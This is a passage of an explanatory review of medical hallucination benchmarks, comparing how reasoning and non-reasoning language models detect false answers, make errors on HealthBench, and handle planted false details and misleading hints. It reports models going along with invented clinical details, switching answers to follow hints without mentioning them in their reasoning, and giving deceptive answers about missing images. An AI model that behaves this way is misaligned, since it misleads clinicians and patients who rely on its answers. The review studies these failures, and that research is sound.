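The original study includes one nearly matched pair of models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to imitate R1's written reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's own chat version. The match is imperfect because DeepSeek started from the base model, so the distilled model lacks Meta's instruction training.

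Pandit and colleagues report precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that really are false, and F1, which combines precision with recall $R$, the share of false answers that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1}$$

For the distilled model, recall is $0.514 \times 0.570 / (1.140 - 0.514) \approx 0.47$. For Llama it is about 0.39. If half of the answers are false, the share of true answers that a model wrongly flags is $R(1-P)/P$, and accuracy follows from recall and this share. The last three columns of the table are calculated this way. All columns describe the test without the abstract.

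| Model | F1 | Precision | False answers caught | True answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.723 | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.522 | 0.791 | 39% | 10% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 0.570 | 47% | 35% | 56% |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 0.619 | 0.657 | 59% | 31% | 64% |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.570 | 0.518 | 63% | 59% | 52% |
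| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 0.484 | 0.490 | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| Med42 (medical) | 0.416 | 0.829 | 28% | 6% | 61% |

The distilled model and Llama have almost the same F1, but the distilled model is worse at telling true answers from false ones. It catches 8 more false answers per hundred than Llama does, but wrongly flags 25 more true answers per hundred.

F1 hides this because it doesn't count true answers that a model correctly accepts. A program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, higher than every model in the study except GPT-4o. Pandit and colleagues observe that larger models are not necessarily better detectors, citing Qwen2.5-3B, which has a higher F1 than Qwen2.5-7B (0.606 against 0.553). But the smaller model's implied accuracy is 49%, no better than guessing, while the larger one's is 64%.

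The same problem affects the hard items, where the distilled model's higher F1 (0.444 against Llama's 0.372) is not evidence of skill. The distilled model flags about 41% of answers overall, and flagging that share at random would give an F1 of about 0.45. On easy items, where knowledge should help more, Llama scores higher, with 0.679 against 0.589.

Medical fine-tuning can make a model label more answers as false without making it more accurate. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, has a much higher F1 than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but the same implied accuracy. The four medical models average an F1 of 0.522, compared with 0.533 for the general models other than GPT-4o.

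When Pandit and colleagues added the abstract to the prompt, the distilled model moved slightly ahead of Llama, with an F1 of 0.812 against 0.797 and an implied accuracy of 82% against 79%. In a second experiment in the same paper, which used the 1,000 expert-labelled questions and replaced two of the three filter models, Llama scored higher when both models had the abstract, with an F1 of 0.763 against 0.679. The first result would fit the idea that reasoning helps a model compare an answer with a source more than it helps with recall, but the second contradicts it.

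In that experiment, the distilled model flagged most answers, whether true or false. Without the abstract, its F1 was 0.641, well above Llama's 0.501, but its precision was only 0.510. These figures imply that it flagged about 86% of false answers and 83% of true ones. Replacing the filter models changes only the false answers, so it can't explain why the model's false alarms on true answers rose from 35% to 83%. The change of questions is also an unlikely cause, because Llama's false alarm rate stayed near 10%. The cause may be how the test handled the distilled model's output, since the model was told to give only a 0 or 1 but had been trained to write a long chain of thought first. Whatever the cause, these results are weak evidence about reasoning.

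### Letting models say "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues also ran the test with a third option, "not sure". Without the abstract, GPT-4o gave a definite answer to 33.9% of items, and its F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795. With the abstract, it answered 95.2%. The share Qwen2.5-14B answered rose from 27.9% without the abstract to 87.0% with it. Both models abstained much less when they had the information they needed, which suggests that their uncertainty was partly justified.

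Without the abstract, the distilled model and Llama rarely abstained, giving definite answers to 98.1% and 98.2% of items respectively. Training the model to imitate R1's reasoning did not make it abstain more often here, although GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training, answered a similar share (98.4%).

The distilled model's F1 nevertheless rose from 0.514 to 0.660 when the option was available, a larger gain than abstaining on 2% of items can produce. The new wording must have led the model to flag more answers, since its implied recall rose to about 79% while its precision stayed low, at 0.569. When the model was given the abstract, the same option lowered its F1 from 0.812 to 0.689. A doctor couldn't rely on a checker whose threshold shifts this much with the prompt's wording.

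### Full-size reasoning models in MedHELM

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine models, including full-size reasoning models, on 37 benchmarks from Stanford's MedHELM collection. One of these is MedHallu. The MedHallu prompt includes the source abstract, and the score is accuracy, so a model can't do well by flagging every answer as false. The table gives the MedHallu scores from the paper's heat map beside each model's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it won across all 37 benchmarks.

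| Model | MedHallu accuracy | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the best overall win rates but did not lead on MedHallu. R1 tied with GPT-4o near the bottom, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weakest model overall, came fourth. In a preprint of the study, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated that this benchmark could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 0.03. The gap between o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash is smaller than that, but R1 scored 0.08 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is well above the minimum.

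These scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because none of the nine models forms a matched pair with R1 or o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, was not among them. The results show that strong reasoning models had no general advantage in checking a short answer against an abstract. They provide no evidence about calibration, which Bedi and colleagues say they did not assess systematically.

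MedHallu may no longer separate the best models. AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a Stanford data page for MedHELM release 4.0.0, covers 13 models and 2,000 items and marks the test as saturated. That label applies to the version where models are given the abstract, so the task is mostly reading. Detecting false answers is much harder when models must rely on memory, and GPT-4o's F1 in the original study was 0.877 with the abstract and 0.737 without it.

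### Hard for which models?

MedHallu's selection method puts the three filter models at a disadvantage, because a false answer normally entered the test only if at least one of them had accepted it as correct. Suppose each filter model accepts 40% of false answers, independently of the others. At least one of them then accepts $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$ of false answers. Among the answers that enter the test, each filter model has accepted $0.40/0.784 \approx 51\%$, while an equally good model outside the filter would still accept 40%. On the hard items, all three filter models have accepted every false answer, while the outside model would still accept 40%. Real models share many of their errors, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

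The second experiment offers a rough check, because Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were filter models in it but not in the main test. Without the abstract, Gemma 2 2B's F1 score fell from 0.553 in the main test to 0.482 in the second, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 0.499 to 0.455. Qwen2.5-14B, which was never a filter model, stayed at about 0.62, and Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.522 to 0.501. Selection would produce this pattern, but the scores varied between runs by as much as these drops.

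Newer models therefore have an advantage over the filter models that is unrelated to reasoning. In MedHELM, o3-mini beat GPT-4o mini by 10 points, and part of that gap may exist because GPT-4o mini helped select the questions. Selection also affects which errors the test contains. Long reasoning might make a model vulnerable to a particular kind of false answer, such as one with a detailed but wrong mechanism, but the test would usually lack such answers unless they also fooled one of the three small models.

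### From planted errors to real ones

Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, criticise MedHallu for covering only question answering. They built a larger detection dataset that also includes clinical notes and summaries, and scored models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and true statements. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.72, and Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length, scored 0.76. The older Llama 3 scored 0.70 with 8 billion parameters and 0.87 with 70 billion. Size may matter more than reasoning here, but the dataset may also favour Llama models, because Lamarche and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write statements and to remove items whose label did not match its answer.

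They also tested the models on errors that language models had made on their own while summarising doctor-patient conversations, with clinical experts marking the hallucinations. Scores dropped to 0.63 for Llama 3 70B, 0.62 for Qwen3-8B, 0.54 for Llama 3 8B and 0.46 for gpt-oss-20b. With only 170 samples, each score has a margin of error of about 0.07 or 0.08. All four did much worse than on the artificial errors, so a high score on planted errors such as MedHallu's may overstate how well a model would catch real ones.

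False answers would probably also be rarer in a clinic than in MedHallu, where about half the answers are false. When GPT-4o is given the abstract, its published scores imply that it catches 87% of false answers and wrongly flags 12% of true ones. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were false, it would catch about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 111 true ones, so 28% of its warnings would be correct.

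## HealthBench: error rates across OpenAI's models

Unlike MedHallu, HealthBench tests the answers a model writes when a patient or doctor asks for help. OpenAI released it in May 2025 and later used part of it to compare hallucination in seven of its own models. The GPT-5 models made far fewer errors than the older models. The differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models were smaller, and a non-reasoning GPT-5 model made fewer errors than every earlier reasoning model tested.

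### How HealthBench scores an answer

According to HLTH (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 simulated conversations, and the model has to respond as well as it can to the user's last message in each. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Ethan Goh of Stanford welcomed this approach because models were already scoring close to 100% on multiple-choice medical exams.

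According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the answer would mislead the user. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

Suppose a rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for a wrong drug dose. An answer that earns all the points but also gives a wrong dose scores $(20 - 8)/20 = 0.6$. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 0.5, although everything in it is true. The overall score rewards completeness as well as accuracy, so it can't be read as a hallucination rate.

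OpenAI also released two subsets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only highly validated criteria.

### What OpenAI counted as an error

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5, introduced a measure called HealthBench Hard Hallucinations. It uses examples in both subsets, so they are difficult and at least two physicians validated each one. The error rate is an average over several of the physician-agreed tests in the original HealthBench paper. The card refers readers to that paper for the tests and doesn't give the number of conversations.

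OpenAI's chart labels the same measure "inaccuracies", so it covers factual mistakes in general, not only fabrication. A rate of 15.8% means that the model failed these tests 15.8% of the time on average, not that 15.8% of its claims were false.

Two further measures use Consensus examples. They cover failure to inform the user appropriately when a situation is ambiguous but may be urgent, and failure to adjust for local differences in disease, standard care or access to care. A model can fail either test by leaving something out, without saying anything false. None of the three measures uses the model's confidence, so they provide no evidence about calibration.

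The error rates below come from OpenAI's chart of the three measures. The last column shows overall scores from another OpenAI chart, where higher is better.

| Model | Reasoning model | Hallucinations, hard cases | Errors, urgent cases | Errors, global health | Overall score, HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 15.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 11.1% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 7.9% |
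| o3 | Yes | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 31.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 11.9% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 25.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 46.2% |

### A larger step between generations

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had only modestly lower error rates than GPT-4o in the hard cases, 30% lower for o1 and 18% lower for o3. The small differences among o1, o3 and o4-mini probably mean little. Even if the hallucination subset included all 1,000 Hard conversations, each rate would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and a smaller subset would have a wider margin. At most, we can conclude that o3 was no better than o1, despite being a much stronger model overall.

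OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The hallucination rate fell by 12.2 points from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the non-reasoning models, and by 11.3 points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning models. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same generation was much smaller. GPT-4o's rate was 2.9 to 4.7 points higher than the early reasoning models' rates, and gpt-5-main's was 2.0 points higher than gpt-5-thinking's.

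Reasoning may still help. In the newer generation, gpt-5-thinking failed less than half as often as gpt-5-main, a gap of 2.0 points. But OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the two models share a base model, size or training data, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone. The small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did no better than gpt-5-main on hallucinations, although it did much better on global health.

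Using GPT-4o as the older baseline may also make the early reasoning models look better, because it was released in 2024, almost a year before o3. GPT-4.1, released in the same month as o3, would have been a fairer comparison, but it isn't in the chart. When HealthBench came out, The Decoder singled out GPT-4.1 for reducing worst-case errors on HealthBench Consensus. That result calls for some caution because GPT-4.1 was also the grader.

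In urgent cases, the error rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o, 18.5% for o1 and 3.4% for o3. The largest drop was between o1 and o3, which were both trained to reason, so something else about o3, such as its data or the amount of training, must account for much of the difference. A study that compared GPT-4o with only one of them would have found that reasoning training made little difference if it used o1, or that it removed more than four-fifths of the errors if it used o3.

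A good overall score did not guarantee a low error rate either. o3 scored four times as high as o1 on HealthBench Hard, but its hallucination rate was about the same. o3 also outscored gpt-5-main, 31.6% to 25.5%, although its hallucination rate was more than three times as high. Similarly, OpenAI's small open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, beat GPT-4o on HealthBench as a whole (42.5% to 32.0%) but did worse on the physician-agreed Consensus criteria (82.6% to 88.7%).

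### What changed in training

OpenAI describes GPT-5's training only in general terms, so nobody outside the company can tell which change reduced the health errors. According to the system card, gpt-5-main had a 26% lower rate of false claims than GPT-4o on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and a 77% lower error rate on the hard health cases. The two tests count errors differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI did something specific to health. OpenAI also lists health as one of three uses for which it particularly improved GPT-5.

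For the reasoning models, part of the explanation may be that OpenAI trained them to guess less. This is clearest for the small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, and consists mostly of abstentions. Both models are reasoning models. The newer one answered no more questions correctly than o4-mini, but it declined to answer about half the questions and so gave about a third as many wrong answers. An all-or-nothing benchmark, the kind Kalai and colleagues criticise, would rank o4-mini slightly higher.

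OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of chart questions, it classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. The same situation arises when a patient asks about a scan but forgets to attach it. OpenAI doesn't connect this training to the HealthBench results, and SimpleQA isn't a medical test. Still, the results fit the argument that guessing depends on what training rewards.

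A version of HealthBench that checks individual claims allows a more direct comparison. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a leaderboard from early 2026, lists two versions of Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical reasoning model. The checker refuted 4.68% of claims from the version trained without a reward for factual accuracy, 2.45% from the version trained with one, and 2.37% from GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

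### How much length could explain

OpenAI's 2025 card doesn't report the length of the answers behind the error rates, but a rough calculation shows how much of the differences length could explain. Treat each rate as the chance that an answer contains at least one error. If every claim has the same independent chance $q$ of being false, an answer with $n$ claims has an error rate of

$$r = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

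For two models with the same $q$, the ratio of the number of claims is

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \frac{\ln(1-r_2)}{\ln(1-r_1)}$$

The error rate for o3 was 12.9%, about 16% higher than o1's 11.1%. If o3's answers contained about 16% more claims than o1's, that alone would explain the difference. It may even be that o3 was more accurate per claim but wrote more.

Answer length can't plausibly explain the drop in error rate from 12.9% for o3 to 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking. If $q$ were the same for both models, gpt-5-thinking's answers would have to contain 88% fewer claims than o3's. Answers that short would be unlikely to earn the highest overall score in the comparison.

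The overall scores are more sensitive to length, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts them for the average answer length $L$, in characters:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - k\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

The penalty $k$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 had a higher raw HealthBench score than GPT-6 Astra (58.4 to 56.9), but its answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

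Answer length may also explain why Astra's raw score on HealthBench Hard, 34.2, is 12 points below the 46.2 OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking a year earlier. At 3.92 points per 500 characters, gpt-5-thinking's answers would have to be about 1,500 characters longer than Astra's to explain the whole gap. OpenAI may also have changed the test settings between the two cards, so the lower score is poor evidence that its models got worse at medicine.

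### HealthBench Professional and later models

By September 2026, OpenAI considered the original HealthBench close to a noise ceiling for the best models, meaning the remaining differences are mostly scoring noise. On the Consensus subset, gpt-5-thinking scored 95.7 in 2025, and Astra scored 95.4 before adjustment. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

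OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares models from three companies on this test. The table uses the announcement's length-adjusted scores, except for Astra and GPT-5.5, whose figures come from the system card. OpenAI first reported 63.4 for Astra, then corrected a misconfigured test.

| Model | Developer | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
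| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 51.8 |

OpenAI designed this test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. A grader may give higher scores to answers in the style of its own model family, which matters here because only 0.4 points separate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic's system refused a request to Fable 5.1, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5, so the Fable 5.1 score partly reflects another model. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, so its score is a weak guide to how Google's strongest models would do.

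Outside researchers can test how much the grader affects scores on the original benchmark, because a UK government library of AI evaluations includes a version of *HealthBench* that lets the user choose the grader model. Changing the grader would not remove a developer's other advantage on its own test, which is that its idea of a good answer shapes both the training and the rubrics.

HealthBench Professional scores also don't measure hallucination separately. A model could gain four points by including more useful detail while making just as many false claims. The table therefore doesn't directly update the 2025 error rates or show whether Claude or Gemini fabricates more than GPT.

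### Fast models and thinking models in 2026

The size of the gap between OpenAI's fast and thinking models was still disputed in 2026, partly because OpenAI's own figures conflicted. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, performed comparably to the company's frontier Thinking models on its most challenging health evaluations. If so, long reasoning would add little to the quality of health answers. But in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated ChatGPT models, gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, 13.4 points below GPT-5.5's score in the Astra card. On HealthBench Hard, the gap was 8.6 points.

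The June claim was based on an aggregate of several evaluations, so GPT-5.5 Instant may have made up the difference on the others. The versions and settings may also have differed. Until OpenAI publishes results for both models under the same conditions, the HealthBench Professional scores are a reason to doubt that the fast model had caught up.

There is better evidence that the fast models improved on their predecessors. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these with answers from several models, in 3,500 reviews covering qualities including accuracy, communication and completeness. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of both the physicians and the older models. Physicians may write short answers when they aren't paid to be thorough, so the comparison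 with them is less informative than the comparison between models.

OpenAI also runs automated monitors on ChatGPT's health conversations. In June it reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% over two months, during which it released GPT-5.5 Instant. Unlike benchmarks, this measures real use, but OpenAI gave neither the starting rate nor the monitors' accuracy. A drop of about 71% could be from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%, which would mean very different things for the more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week.

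The August card includes a test closer to the 2025 hallucination measure. A grading model with web access checked answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was more than 60% lower. OpenAI didn't report results for the medical questions separately, and Sol and Luna differ from GPT-5.5 Instant in more than reasoning time.

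OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with different amounts of reasoning on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. These conversations covered all subjects, not only health. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so longer thinking can't explain it, and better training is the more likely cause.

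## False details and misleading hints in the question

HealthBench counts errors that the model introduces. In a clinic, the question may also contain an error because a doctor mistyped the name of a test or copied an old mistake into a new note. A safe answer then has to point out the error. Researchers test this by planting invented details in patient cases, hinting at wrong answers, and asking about diseases that don't exist. Many models fail these tests often, although a one-line warning can help a lot. Evidence on the effect of reasoning is limited because only one comparison varies how much the same model reasons, and many of the answers in that comparison were incomplete.

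### One invented detail in each case

In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of six models in *Communications Medicine*. Physicians designed 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models reviewed the cases first with no extra guidance, then with one line added to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate.

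According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong, or left it out. Passing an answer that leaves the detail out is generous, because a model that skips "serum neurostatin" doesn't alert the doctor to an error in the record. This rule also favours short answers, since a model that comments on every finding has to address the fake one. The score covers only the planted detail, whereas *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark that plants misinformation in health, finance and law questions, also assesses the factual accuracy of long answers.

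Without the warning, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%. GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate, 53%, so the 50% probably comes from one part of the test. A distilled DeepSeek model had the highest, at over 80%. It is the only one of the six models that Medical Economics links to reasoning training, but without a score for its base model, its result is weak evidence against such training. In MedHallu, a distilled DeepSeek model made the opposite error, flagging many true answers as false. The MedHallu prompt asked for a verdict on an answer, while in this test the model had to question the false detail without being asked.

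Lowering the temperature, which makes output less random, had no real effect. This suggests that the models usually accepted the fake details, rather than doing so only in occasional unlucky samples.

The warning reduced the average rate by a third, from 66% to 44%, although Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, described this as cutting errors nearly in half. GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, to 23%.

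### GPT-5 was worse by default and better with a warning

The same group then tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. One cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
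| Average of the six models in the first study | 66% | 44% |

A rate of 7.67% is 23 out of 300, which suggests that the group ran each of 300 cases once. If so, the 12-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o without the warning has a margin of error of about 8 points, so GPT-5 was probably worse. With the warning, GPT-5's rate was a third of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the false details, but it usually didn't question them unless the prompt told it to be careful.

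This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's figures, in which the GPT-5 models made far fewer errors than GPT-4o on hard health conversations. The two tests may measure different skills, since a model can become more accurate about real medicine and still accept whatever the user tells it. The implications for reasoning are also unclear, because the study's abstract doesn't specify whether the group used a reasoning version of GPT-5.

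The warning may also make the model dismiss real but unusual findings, which these rates don't measure. A model that doubted everything would score perfectly, as it would on Med-HALT's fake questions.

### False claims in hospital notes, and missing scans

Klang co-led a larger study with more realistic material, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to AARC's *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026), the researchers inserted a fabricated recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries. They also tested common health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports more than a million prompts across nine models, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models.

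The models accepted false claims in discharge notes more often than in social media posts. Klang attributes this to models treating confident medical language as true by default. Another possible reason is that models may have seen public corrections of common myths in training, whereas no corrections exist for a recommendation that researchers invented for one patient's notes.

A question can also mislead by leaving out information. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which researchers left out the images that medical questions relied on. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. That is far below GPT-5's 65% on invented details. A missing image may be easier to notice than a fake lab test, and OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking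 to admit when an image was missing.

Every error counts equally in these percentages, however serious it is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tests five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They sort errors by severity because a clinician who acts on a fabricated treatment protocol can do harm that a fabricated citation would not cause.

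### MedOmni-45°: hints that point to a wrong answer

*MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark that Ji, Guo and colleagues presented at the AAAI-26 conference, adds misleading hints to exam questions instead of inventing medical facts. Of the 1,804 questions, 500 come from MedMCQA, a public set of medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the other 1,304 from textbooks and licensing exams, and medical annotators checked them.

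There are seven kinds of hint:

- an appeal to a clinical guideline
- a suggestion from the user
- formatting that highlights one option
- a tip from an unreliable source
- a clue in the prompt's structure or metadata
- a scoring context that favours one option
- a reference to the model's own earlier response

Each kind of hint is worded in two ways that favour different options, so every question has 14 versions with a hint and one without. Seven models gave about 189,000 responses in total.

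The first of the three measures is accuracy on the questions without hints. The second is sycophancy, the share of cases in which a hint changes the model's answer to the option it favours. For question $q$, let $b_q$ be the answer without a hint, $h_{p,q}$ the option that hint $p$ favours, and $a_{p,q}$ the answer with the hint:

$$\text{Sycophancy} = \Pr\bigl(a_{p,q} = h_{p,q} \ \text{and}\ b_q \neq h_{p,q}\bigr)$$

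Ji and colleagues report anti-sycophancy, which is 1 minus this value, so higher is better. The responses were partly random (temperature 0.5), and the formula would also count a switch that happened by chance.

The third measure, faithfulness, concerns whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model gives in to it. The printed formula gives the share of all cases in which the model both switches and mentions the hint. By that formula, faithfulness could never exceed sycophancy. But the reasoning model QwQ-32B reached 84% faithfulness while resisting hints better than average, which the formula doesn't allow. A figure caption calls the measure a conditional probability, so the reported scores are probably

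$$\text{Faithfulness} = \Pr\bigl(\text{mentions the hint} \mid a_{p,q} = h_{p,q},\ b_q \neq h_{p,q}\bigr)$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that contain hints, switches to the option the hint favours on 20, and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 15 of those. Its anti-sycophancy is 80% and its faithfulness is 75%. All 20 switches are failures to resist the hint, but a reader could see what caused 15 of them.

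The table gives accuracy without hints. HuatuoGPT-o1 appears in the study as a medical model, but it also had reasoning training.

| Model | Reasoning model | Self-built questions | MedMCQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 85.1% | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Yes | 85.6% | 74.8% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 85.4% | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 84.8% | 74.0% | 81.8% |
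| o4-mini-high | Yes | 82.8% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes (distilled) | 82.6% | 67.6% | 78.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 81.3% | 70.2% | 78.2% |

No model appears in both base and reasoning forms, although Ji and colleagues describe the selection as covering both variants. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size could have been a baseline for QwQ-32B or the distilled model, and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off could have been its own baseline.

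The closest comparison is between GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, which are different models from the same company. Both resisted hints about 10 percentage points more often than the open models. This suggests that OpenAI's other training matters more for resistance than reasoning does. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall, but o4-mini-high was better at calculations (89.0% vs. 84.1%) and worse on simulated clinical cases (75.2% vs. 83.3%).

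GPT-4o and o4-mini-high can't be compared on faithfulness. GPT-4o scored only about 20% to 30%, but Ji and colleagues left out o4-mini-high because it often didn't show its reasoning. In the preprint, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless placed o4-mini-high among the models with low safety, a claim that isn't in the published version.

Among the open models, QwQ-32B was the most faithful and came closest to the 45° line in the benchmark's name. The line marks where accuracy equals safety, a weighted sum of faithfulness and anti-sycophancy. A model with 40% accuracy and 40% safety would sit exactly on this line, although Ji and colleagues treat it as an ideal. The safety score also rises when a model mentions a hint that it then follows, which is how GPT-4o resisted hints better than QwQ-32B but scored lower on safety. For a study of hallucination, anti-sycophancy is the more relevant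 measure.

Ji and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and safety, with a correlation of −0.53. With only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than one time in five. The 4,096-token limit on responses may also have lowered the reasoning models' scores. QwQ-32B had the lowest score on calculations, 73.6%, even though working through steps should help most there. It may have run out of tokens.

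Hints that appealed to guidelines did little damage, which fits poorly with Klang's view that authoritative medical language is what misleads models. Hints in the prompt's structure and references to the model's earlier response each reduced average faithfulness to below 10%. However, the references to an earlier response rarely changed the final answer, so their faithfulness score is probably based on few cases.

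### PhantomBench: terms that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asks models about 62,411 things that don't exist, nearly half of them medical. A program made the medical terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Convulorrhea", by recombining parts of real ones. Jung and Gonen then discarded any term that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some remaining terms are close to real medicine. For example, levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explained "levamisole dermatitis" would count as hallucinating even if much of its answer were true.

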